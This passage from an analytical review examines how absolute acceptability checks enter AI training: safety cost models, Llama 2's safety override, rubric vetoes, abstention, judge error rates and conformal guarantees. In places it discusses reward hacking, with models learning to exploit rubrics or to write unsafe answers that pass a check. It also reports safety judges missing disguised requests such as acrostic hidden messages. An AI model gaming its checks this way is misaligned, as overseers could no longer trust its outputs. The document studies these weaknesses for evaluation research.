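This objection depends on how often training counts each label. If every cost starts at zero, each of the least safe answer's four comparisons pushes its cost up with a strength of ½, while a single label pushes it down with the same strength. But the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes an answer's label in every pair that contains the answer, so four label terms cancel the push from the least safe answer's four comparisons. The imbalance that Pandit and colleagues describe therefore arises only if a developer counts each label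 once.

Pandit and colleagues' examples of actual mistakes are more convincing. In one, a user writing a book asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response is that this is impossible without a lockpick, with a suggestion to call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this harmless answer a cost of 0.80, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. They attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking", which may be a more serious problem than the balance between labels and comparisons.

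Their solution is to train the cost model on safety labels alone, and they report that it agrees with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. Anything with a possible malicious use is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so the model may still reject legitimate answers. Dai and colleagues had found a classifier less useful than a mixture of labels and comparisons, but the two teams used different classifiers and data, so it isn't clear which approach is better.

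Pandit and colleagues also replace the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that this enforces safety on average rather than for each answer. People preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a win rate doesn't show how many of those answers were harmful.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test that can reject the whole model. They set aside some prompts, train the model on the rest, and measure the cost of its answers to the prompts they set aside. They then calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

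mean + t × (standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. This gives the developer an outside option for the model as a whole, though the test still covers only the average cost.

The test also has a weakness that Safe RLHF avoided. Chittepu and colleagues dropped the label terms from the loss and trained the cost model on comparisons alone, so its zero is arbitrary again. Suppose 1,000 test answers have a mean cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% bound is about −0.1, and the language model passes. Adding 0.3 to every cost would fit the comparisons just as well, but the bound would be 0.2 and the language model would fail. The guarantee is sound for the cost model's scores, but without labels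 those scores don't show whether the answers are safe.

Other successors change the constraint or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, called RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs rather than their average. This could prevent many safe answers from offsetting a few very harmful ones. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights.

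### Llama 2's safety override

Meta used an absolute check in the reward when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators chose the safer of two answers and also recorded whether each was safe. Meta left out pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it expected people to prefer safer answers. In 18% of the remaining pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. In the other 82%, the answers were either both safe (47%) or both unsafe (35%).

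Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each scoring answers between 0 and 1. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. High helpfulness therefore couldn't make up for a very low safety score.

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe answers. The tags helped with some of these misses, because the safety score always counted on tagged prompts. If the cut-off missed an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt, that answer could still be rewarded for a high helpfulness score.

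The rule can also give an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe but unhelpful answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives 0.05. A developer could prevent this by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer below the safety cut-off.

The rule also did not reject any answers. When every answer to a prompt scored below 0.15, the least unsafe one still had the highest reward. Meta rescaled the combined scores to a standard average and spread before using them for training, so the check changed which score counted but did not set a minimum score.

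### Rubrics with essential criteria

Many newer systems calculate the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the basic method and notes that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case with only one criterion.

Each mark is an absolute judgment, but in a weighted sum, good performance on extra criteria can offset failure on essential ones. To prevent this, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the sum to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, only partly meets two or more of them, or has a fault such as endless repetition.

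Suppose a rubric for the dosage question gives 3 points for the essential requirement, a dose within the limit, and 1 point for each of four extras, such as listing side effects. The reward is the fraction of the 7 points that an answer earns.

| Answer | Weighted sum | With the essential criterion enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mg, with all four extras | 0.57 | 0 |
| 900 mg, with one extra | 0.14 | 0 |
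| 100 mg, with no extras | 0.43 | 0.43 |

A plain sum of the scores ranks a thorough answer that recommends an overdose above a brief one that gives the right dose. Enforcing the essential criterion, that the dose is correct, reverses the ranking.

Enforcing the criterion also changes what a model learns when all its answers are bad. If the model writes only the two overdose answers, the plain sum rewards the 300 mg answer for its extras. If the essential criterion is enforced, both answers score zero, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. This is an improvement if the extras have little to do with safety. But on a task where small improvements to wrong answers lead to right ones, as with the route problems, it discards a useful signal.

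Other methods apply a similar veto to particular faults. *CARE* (2026) adds pass-or-fail checks to stop a model exploiting its rubric and multiplies the reward by them, so failing any check makes the whole reward zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images, and a confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. However, the judge marking these criteria sees the model's answer and the written criterion but not the image, so if whoever wrote the criterion misread the image, the judge can't check the image to find the mistake.

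*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a less drastic remedy. It notes that a weighted sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion, however difficult, so a model can meet the easy criteria and neglect the one that matters. Its method groups related criteria and gives most of the reward for completing a group. If a model meets three criteria independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, it completes the group with probability p₁p₂p₃. A small improvement in p₃ raises the expected reward for completing the group in proportion to p₁p₂. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, improving the third criterion raises that reward nine times as much as an equal improvement in either of the others (0.81 against 0.09).

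All of these rewards depend on the judge marking the criteria correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric score as a stand-in for quality and compares the training judge's marks with a panel's, counting false positives and false negatives for each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for "vacuous credit", where a judge still marks a criterion as met after the researchers remove the required evidence from the answer. For example, a judge might credit an answer with stating the safe limit because it discusses limits at length, even though the number is missing.

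A veto makes such errors more important. If the judge wrongly passes the dose, the overdose answer gets back all the credit for its extras. The risk of wrongly vetoing a good answer grows with the number of essential criteria. If a judge wrongly fails each of five criteria 5% of the time, independently, a perfect answer will get a reward of zero about 23% of the time.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

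Developers who train on pairs can apply the acceptability threshold before training. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that answers questions about images. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt. A judge marked each answer against a rubric three times, giving no, half or full credit for each criterion, and the researchers kept the median mark.

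An answer could be the chosen one in a pair only if it received full credit on every essential criterion, except that one could receive half credit. The rejected answer had to fail at least one essential criterion or receive half credit on at least two. The two answers' scores also had to differ by a minimum amount. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on up to four pairs per prompt, choosing the pairs with the largest score differences and using no answer more than twice.

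These rules prevent the training from rewarding one overdose for being smaller than another. The model trained with them scored 61.0 on the team's own benchmark, compared with 58.4 when the researchers dropped the requirements on essential criteria. The untrained model scored 59.5, or 52.4 when instructed to be as concise as the trained models. The researchers removed the requirements for chosen and rejected answers together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the minimum standard for chosen answers.

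Filtering training examples on the final outcome alone lowered the model's average on three public tests of visual reasoning from 81.1 to 75.8, while filtering with rubrics raised it to 82.7. An absolute standard can therefore be too crude to select good training examples, perhaps because an answer can be right despite poor reasoning.

The method discards any prompt that yields no valid pair. That includes every prompt on which all 32 answers fall below the minimum standard, so the model learns nothing from the questions it answers worst. The standard also applies only to the training data, so the trained model has no threshold for rejecting its own answers once deployed.

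A preference pair scored 9 and 7 can be more useful for training than one scored 3 and 1, even though the gap is the same. *AIR* (2025) compared DPO training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 with training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of gaps similar. The high-scoring pairs gave results 9.35 points better overall, though prompts that produce high-scoring answers may differ in other ways, which could account for part of the difference. Yao and colleagues also showed that pairs of wrong answers can be useful, so these results are a reason to prefer high-scoring pairs when they are available, but not to discard every low-scoring one.

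### What is lost when annotators' rejections are dropped

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, let annotators reject both responses in a pair and left those rejections out of the data. Three to five people compared each pair, choosing one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers did not allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely for small differences. A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

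Excluding these votes is reasonable when training a reward model to rank answers, since they contain no preference. But they are the only votes in the comparison task that give direct evidence of acceptability, and an outside-option model needs them. The researchers don't report a separate count of rejections. They report only that fewer than 10% of the samples had under three usable votes, a figure that combines rejections with skipped tasks.

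The researchers excluded individual votes rather than whole pairs, so a pair could stay in the dataset after somebody had rejected both answers. If the only pharmacist who knows the dosage limit rejects both answers and two others slightly prefer 300 mg, only the other two votes remain, and they look like a mild, uncontroversial preference.

The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and those ratings are still available. A developer can use them to find pairs in which both answers scored poorly. The ratings only partly replace the rejections, because a low helpfulness rating can mean that an answer is vague or incomplete rather than unacceptable.

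### Abstention as a candidate

If every set of candidates includes an acceptable response, a judge can reach an acceptable result by comparison alone. The legal reward model in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses abstention as the acceptable response when the documents it receives don't contain the answer.

The researchers started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they made six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the passage with the answer, and three excluded both that passage and others on the same topic. Four language models answered from each set, and an AI judge labelled every response as an attempt, an abstention or unusable. It also labelled attempts for faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. The researchers used these labels to derive 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600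 possible comparisons.

The researchers discarded ties between attempts, so the number of useful pairs for a question the passages didn't answer depended on how many of the four models abstained. One abstention gives three pairs and two give four. If all four models invent an answer, there are no pairs, so training leaves out the questions that every model got wrong. A developer could solve this by adding a standard abstention to every set of attempts.

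Abstentions are usually short, so a reward model trained on them can learn to prefer short responses instead of checking whether the evidence supports them. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. The researchers then rewrote responses so that the good and bad ones had similar lengths. Training on these pairs and a general dataset brought accuracy to 84.9%.

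That figure measures how often the model ranks the preferred response first, on a small test set of 156 pairs. The researchers didn't test whether a system using the model would abstain at the right times. AI judges supplied the labels. Relabelling with other AI judges preserved about 92% of the preferences, but no legal experts checked the labels.

The rule for questions that the passages do answer is a more serious limitation. It prefers any attempt at an answer to an abstention, and considers faithfulness and correctness only when both responses are attempts. Suppose the documents include the painkiller's leaflet, and one response gives the 300 mg answer while the other abstains. The rule prefers the 300 mg answer, which is an overdose, because the leaflet contains the right dose and the model should have found it.

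This encourages models to use the evidence they have, but it makes abstention a fallback only when evidence is missing. To protect the patient as well, the rule would have to rank a correct answer first, an abstention second and a wrong answer last. Someone would then need to judge whether each attempt was correct, which is the absolute judgment the comparison was supposed to avoid.

### Mixing ratings with comparisons

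Ratings and comparisons can also be combined in the scoring. Wang and colleagues had both for the same answers, so they could test each kind of reward model fairly. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons only, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
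| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

The last row shows the result of extending the second stage's changes to the model's weights by about half. The gains are small, but the two kinds of data probably complement each other, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

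However, the combined model's scores lost the absolute meaning of the ratings. The model trained on ratings alone usually gives scores between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. After the second stage, which uses only comparisons, the best model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the ratings model for filtering data with an absolute cut-off, and the comparison model for RLHF.

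So the combination improved ranking but made the scores less suitable for deciding whether an answer is good enough. A developer could keep both models, using the ratings model to reject poor answers and the combined model to choose among the rest. The developer would still need to test the cut-off against the standard that matters, because an answer can seem mostly helpful and still contain a dangerous dose.

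Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, combine the two kinds of judgment without retraining the judge. The judge compares answers in pairs and also grades each from 1 to 10. The method then looks for the set of scores s that makes both kinds of evidence most likely, by multiplying their probabilities:

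P(scores) ∝ [product over pairs of P(s_i − s_j | comparison)] × [product over answers of P(s_n | grade)].

Each grade becomes a bell curve centred on a weighted score like the one Liusie and colleagues used. If the judge is unsure about the grade, the curve is wide and the grade counts for less.

A three-billion-parameter FlanT5 judge ranked 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Adding just 16 grades to the 240 comparisons for each article raised its average rank correlation with human ratings from 42.3 to 43.2, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. When the researchers chose the most informative comparisons first, the combined method did better than the full set of comparisons alone while using only a fraction of them.

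The combined scores have a fixed level, but it comes entirely from the grades, because the comparisons don't depend on the level of the scores. Suppose the judge grades the 300 mg answer 6 and the 900 mg answer 7, with equal certainty, while its comparisons strongly indicate that the 300 mg answer is better by one point. The combined scores are then 7 and 6. The comparisons have corrected the order, but the average is still 6.5, and both overdoses would pass a cut-off of 5.

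When the grades are equally certain, the average of the combined scores equals the average grade, however many comparisons are made, because comparisons affect only the differences between scores. Adding comparisons therefore won't correct a judge that grades every overdose too generously. Fathullah and Gales tested only the ranking, so their results don't show whether the combined scores could be used with a pass mark.

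Another reason to mix the two formats is to avoid comparing every pair of images. *Think Before You Score* trains its reward model partly on comparisons to make it better at distinguishing relative quality, but then scores images one at a time when training the image generator. This design may also improve the ranking, but it doesn't add an acceptability threshold.

### Costs and remaining gaps

A developer can combine several of these designs. For example, safety labels can help set a cut-off for the reward, and the system can send a stock abstention when every answer falls below it. The developer still needs to test the cut-off separately, because the acceptable error rate depends on how often answers are bad and how much harm the bad ones do.

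| Where the absolute judgment enters | What it adds | What it costs | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on compared answers | A zero point at the annotators' safety boundary | A safety label for every answer and a separate cost model | Harmful answers hidden by a safe average, and dangers the annotators don't recognise |
| Reward | A low or zero reward for a serious failure, whatever the answer's other merits | Labelled answers to set a cut-off, or a rubric for every prompt | Faults that the judge or rubric overlooks, and, with a strict veto, any signal from sets in which every answer fails |
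| Choice of training pairs | A minimum standard for the answers a model learns to prefer | Many candidates and repeated judging for each prompt | Prompts on which every answer fails, and bad answers from the finished model |
| Candidate set | An acceptable fallback that can win a comparison | Suitable abstentions, similar in length to the other answers | Wrong answers that the preference rule still ranks above abstaining |
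| Scoring | A more accurate ranking | Ratings or grades as well as comparisons | A tested pass mark, and errors that raise every grade |

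## How is the standard set, and how reliable must the check be?

Each of these designs depends on somebody deciding what counts as acceptable and a judge applying that decision correctly. Either can go wrong. A pharmacist may use an outdated limit for the painkiller, or she may know the right limit but miss the sentence that gives a higher dose.

### Where a standard comes from

One option is to write the standard down as a policy or rubric. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese safety benchmark called C-SafeQA from an internal policy divided into 269 specific risks. Under this policy, a faithful translation of harmful content is harmful unless the response adds something like criticism or a warning. In one example, a user asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that discussing its dangers only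 creates panic. The benchmark labels the model's accurate translation unsafe.

Many people would say the model simply did its job. A written rule makes verdicts more consistent, but anyone who rejects the rule can also reject the verdict. Yang and colleagues labeled 465 of 37,660 responses "disputed" because they were hard to decide under the policy. The label doesn't measure how many people would dispute the policy itself.

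Developers who use a reference answer still have to decide how closely a new answer must match it, even though this method seems more objective. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, accepted answers to trivia questions if they scored at least 0.3 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. By that measure, "The limit is 300 mg a day" would score about 0.86 against the reference answer "The limit is 100 mg a day", so it would be accepted despite giving the wrong dose.

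A proof can pass a computer check without proving the intended claim. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used AI to translate maths problems and candidate answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When they inspected the successful proofs by hand, only about 43% were faithful to the original problem. The rest proved something irrelevant, or something trivial such as X = X.

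A developer can avoid writing rules by using work that somebody has already accepted, as the freelance benchmark did with the professionals' projects. But a client may have accepted work with an unnoticed fault. Asking experts whether they would accept an answer also avoids written rules, but the standard depends on what they know and expect. A rubric can make experts more consistent. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second person regraded 50 maths exam answers, and the two scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

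### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a check passes 90% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones. It is right 90% of the time, whatever the mix of answers. But the share of passed answers that are bad depends heavily on that mix. If g is the share of all answers that are good, and the check passes a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then

share of passed answers that are bad = (1 − g)b / [ga + (1 − g)b].

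The table applies this to 1,000 answers and adds a stricter check, which passes only 60% of good answers and 1% of bad ones.

| Good answers per 1,000 | Passed by the ordinary check | Share of those that are bad | Passed by the stricter check | Share of those that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 good, 50 bad | 10% | 300 good, 5 bad | 2% |
| 100 | 90 good, 90 bad | 50% | 60 good, 9 bad | 13% |
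| 10 | 9 good, 99 bad | 92% | 6 good, 10 bad | 62% |

If only 10% of answers are acceptable, half of the answers the ordinary check passes are bad. If only 1% are acceptable, nearly all the answers it passes are bad, and rejecting every answer would be more accurate than using the check, because it would be right 99% of the time.

The stricter check refuses more good answers, and whether that is worthwhile also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. With 500 good answers, it refuses 150 more good answers than the ordinary check and keeps out 45 more bad ones. With 100 good answers, it refuses 30 more and keeps out 81 more bad ones. The harm from each kind of error matters too. For example, withholding a correct dose is usually less serious than recommending an overdose.

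*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in email filtering, where the more serious mistake is flagging a legitimate message. With Claude Sonnet 4 scoring the emails, a stricter threshold cut the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also cut the share of phishing and spam caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of 10,000 emails were unwanted, the stricter threshold would wrongly flag about 78 legitimate emails instead of 392 and miss about 13 more unwanted ones.

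The trade-off was much worse with GPT-4o, where the stricter threshold cut the share caught from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. Averaging three scores per email, with some randomness in each, raised the share caught to 73.2% while flagging only 0.5% of legitimate emails.

### Judges that pass too much

AI judges can look accurate because most of the answers they see are good. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by students. Experts checked the feedback from six models and found that about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate, which is lower than the 92.5% it would score by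 passing everything.

Majority voting reduced the largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid from 17.6 percentage points, with the worst single judge, to 14.8. That error fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired many of the missing verdicts. But the judges shared a tendency to be lenient, and the majority still rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When any four of the 14 judges could veto an item, the group rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of valid feedback.

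If a developer knows a judge's error rates, the formula can also run backwards. Suppose a judge passes 96% of valid feedback, 75% of invalid feedback and 94% of a new model's feedback. The valid share is then

(0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 90%.

Jain and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version to all 14 judges, and its estimates of the valid share were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends a similar correction when reporting the quality of AI agents that handle transactions. Such corrections are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but they estimate how many outputs are bad without identifying which ones. They also assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's outputs.

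### Grading mathematics and judging safety

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee accurate grading. Mao and colleagues gave four models a rubric and a reference solution for each of 14 high-school maths problems. The models graded 224 answers written by students and 224 written by AI, and the researchers compared the models' scores with experts' scores. When a score was off by two points, the model had usually missed an important step or wrongly credited one.

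| Judge | Exact score on students' answers | Off by two or more, students' answers | Off by two or more, AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 43% |

The last column is more relevant to overseeing AI, and there the best judge still made a large error on about one answer in eight. The paper doesn't report false-acceptance rates, because the judges gave scores rather than passes and fails, but many of the errors were lenient. Of 64 large errors by Gemini 3 Pro, 26 were about how heavily to penalise a mistake, often because the judge gave partial credit the rubric didn't allow. In another 20, the judge penalised gaps in the logic less severely than experts did.

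More instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to verify the work before scoring raised its rate of large errors on students' answers from 29% to 35%. Even after seeing two graded answers to the same problem, the two best models stayed below 40% exact agreement. Stronger models have appeared since, and 14 problems is a small sample, but the second human grader's results suggest that an unclear rubric was not the main cause.

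Yang and colleagues report how often safety judges pass unsafe answers. They disguised risky Chinese requests in 21 ways, such as role-play, codes and translation, and collected 35,508 responses from four models. Seven specialised safety judges labelled the responses. Qwen3Guard can also label a response disputed, and those verdicts count as passes in the table.

| Judge | Unsafe answers passed | Safe answers rejected | Accuracy |
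|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 3% | 82% |
| NeMo Guard | 74% | 6% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 8% | 82% |
| PolyGuard | 57% | 69% | 34% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 7% | 84% |
| MD-Judge | 53% | 8% | 83% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36% | 12% | 83% |

A judge that passed everything would have been 80% accurate, because only about 20% of the responses were unsafe. Six of the seven judges did only slightly better, at 81% to 84%. Filtering with YuFeng-XGuard would have cut the unsafe share from 20% to about 9%, and filtering with WildGuard to about 17%. Counting Qwen3Guard's disputed verdicts as rejections would have lowered its false-acceptance rate from 55% to 40%, but it would then have rejected 15% of safe answers.

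The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. All seven judges did especially badly when the first characters of successive lines spelled out a hidden message. They caught at most 26% of those unsafe answers. AI models supplied most of the reference labels and experts checked samples, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

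### Methods that promise a bounded error rate

Instead of choosing a cut-off by eye, a developer can use labelled examples to choose one with a statistical guarantee. Gui and colleagues apply a method called conformal selection to the outputs of AI models. It needs a calibration set of n answers that someone has labelled good or bad, and a score for each answer that predicts whether it is good. For each new answer it calculates

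p = (1 + number of bad calibration answers with the same score or higher) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 999 answers, and nine bad ones score 7 or more. A new answer that scores 7 has p = (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. In a batch of 200 new answers, we would expect about two bad ones to score at least 7. If 20 answers in the batch score that high, about 10% of them are probably bad, and a developer whose target is at most 10% can accept all 20. If only 12 score that high, the estimate rises to 17%, and the method needs a higher cut-off. It accepts as many answers as it can while keeping this estimate within the target.

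The method guarantees that, on average over many batches, at most 10% of accepted answers will be bad, though a particular batch can contain more. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but then the method may accept very few answers or none. The method also doesn't improve the ranking. In a test on screening molecules, *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) found that 66.1% of the method's choices were right, compared with 65.7% of the same number taken from the top of the ranking.

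Related methods certify a threshold with a stated level of confidence. If a threshold accepts k calibration answers and none is bad, a developer can be 90% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 1 − 0.1^(1/k). Certifying an error rate of at most 10% therefore takes 22 accepted answers with none bad, and certifying 1% takes 230. Testing several thresholds on the same data takes more. For the 10% target with up to 20 thresholds, Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, needed 51 accepted answers if none was bad, or about 195 if 5% were.

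These requirements can make a certificate impossible to obtain. Bourigault and colleagues tried to certify answers using Lean proofs from a small translation model. When they tested many thresholds on the same calibration data, they could not certify any of them in 20 random splits of the data. They succeeded in 12 of 20 splits when they chose one threshold on separate data and tested only that one. With a more specialised translation model, testing many thresholds succeeded in 17 of 20 splits, accepting about 48% of problems with 98% accuracy. Taking the model's most common answer was 91% accurate, so for some uses the extra assurance may not be worth refusing half of the problems.

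The stated confidence can also mislead, because every refusal to issue a certificate counts as a success. A method that issues certificates 5% of the time, all of them wrong, still has a failure rate below 10%. Balaji found a milder version of this in simulations. The standard method failed in at most 0.3% of all trials, but in one setting it issued a certificate in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The wrong certificates typically missed their target by only 4% to 12% of its value.

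Which errors the guarantee covers also matters. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge labels factual answers correct or incorrect, searches the web when it is unsure, and abstains if still unsure. The paper bounds the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, counting both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. With a 10% limit, 100 of 1,000 verdicts could be wrong. If the judge approved only 200 answers and all 100 errors were approvals, half of the approved answers would be incorrect. A developer worried about overdoses needs a limit on the share of approved answers that are wrong.

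### When new answers differ from the old ones

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails if the calibration questions are easy and users later ask hard ones.

A change in the share of bad answers alone can break the guarantee. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) considers a calibration set in which 20% of cases are bad and a new population in which 80% are. Even if bad cases have the same distribution of scores in both, four times as many of them will clear any given cut-off as the calibration set would suggest. The actual error rate can then approach 40% when the nominal rate is 10%.

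Dividing by the number of bad calibration answers, rather than by the size of the whole calibration set, fixes this problem. But it makes the method more cautious, and the method may accept nothing if there are few bad examples. The method also still requires bad answers to get similar scores in both populations. Labeling a random sample of the new cases and calibrating on that is safer, but it requires more expert judgments.

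Balaji tested a larger change by calibrating checks on school maths problems and then applying them to other subjects. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, subject and check where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among accepted answers was typically almost as high as the rate among all answers to the new task.

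### Training against the check

Training a model to pass the check breaks the assumption more directly. Suppose the original model rarely writes an overdose answer that the check mistakes for a safe one, so the calibration set contains few such answers. Training rewards every answer that passes, so the model may learn to write unsafe answers that pass more often, and the old calibration set will no longer show how often the check is wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks on robots, makes the same point about conformal failure detectors, which hold for a fixed system but weaken when the system trains against them.

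Even selecting the highest-scoring answer can push a check's error rate above its target. Balaji calibrated checks on single answers and then used them to pick the best of 32. For one check, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Two others ended at 1.12 and 1.25 times the target, and a fourth stayed at about 0.7. Recalibrating on the selected answers restored the guarantee, but with three of the four checks, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers.

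Checks that are hard to fool stay more reliable as the number of candidates grows. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared a learned check on computer programs with one that runs them. When programs were chosen by running them, their true quality kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 2,048, and reached 0.83. With the learned check, true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, even though the check's scores kept rising.

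One remedy is to keep updating the check. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during training, giving more weight to examples the current language model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but the method doesn't bound how often a bad answer passes.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how far the new model can depart from one already known to be safe. If the old model recommends an overdose 0.5% of the time and no answer becomes more than three times as likely, the new model recommends one at most 1.5% of the time. The method uses labelled answers from the old model to decide how much change to allow. This preserves a guarantee after training, but it requires a safe starting model and prompts that stay similar. The limit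 may also rule out improvements that require very different answers.

### Is an absolute judgment just a hidden comparison?

A sceptic could say that a fixed standard is still a comparison, because people learn what a good answer looks like from the answers they have seen. A rating of 3 out of 5 may then just mean "about average". On Chatbot Arena, "both are bad" votes rose even for models that had not changed, which supports this view.

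AI judges' standards can shift too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, showing judges a few examples changed how strict they were but did not always improve their agreement with people. For every acceptable response it wrongly flagged, a judge called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations without examples, depending on the prompt, and about five with them.

I think the sceptic is right about how people form their standards, but a fixed anchor can still catch bad answers that comparing the candidates would miss. A pharmacist who has read answers recommending 900 mg all morning may start to see 300 mg as mild. If she checks each answer against the printed limit of 100 mg, she will still reject both doses.

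This works even when the anchor is another answer and the judgment is a comparison. Suppose a barely acceptable answer scores zero in the Bradley-Terry model. An answer that scores 2 would beat it 88% of the time, and one that scores −2 would beat it only 12% of the time. Comparing the two dosage answers only with each other would not distinguish these cases. The anchor itself has to be acceptable, or an answer could beat it and still be dangerous.

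An anchor also makes it easier to find out why judges disagree. If two pharmacists give different verdicts on the 300 mg answer, they can check whether they are using different limits or whether one of them misread the answer. Different limits call for a decision about the standard, while a misreading calls for a more careful judge.

A developer can measure drift in a judge's standard by repeatedly mixing a fixed set of answers with known labels into her work. If she passes 20 of 200 known bad answers in January and 50 of the same 200 in June, she has become more lenient. The developer can then retrain her or tighten the threshold. If she only ranked answers against each other, she could become just as lenient without changing any of her rankings.
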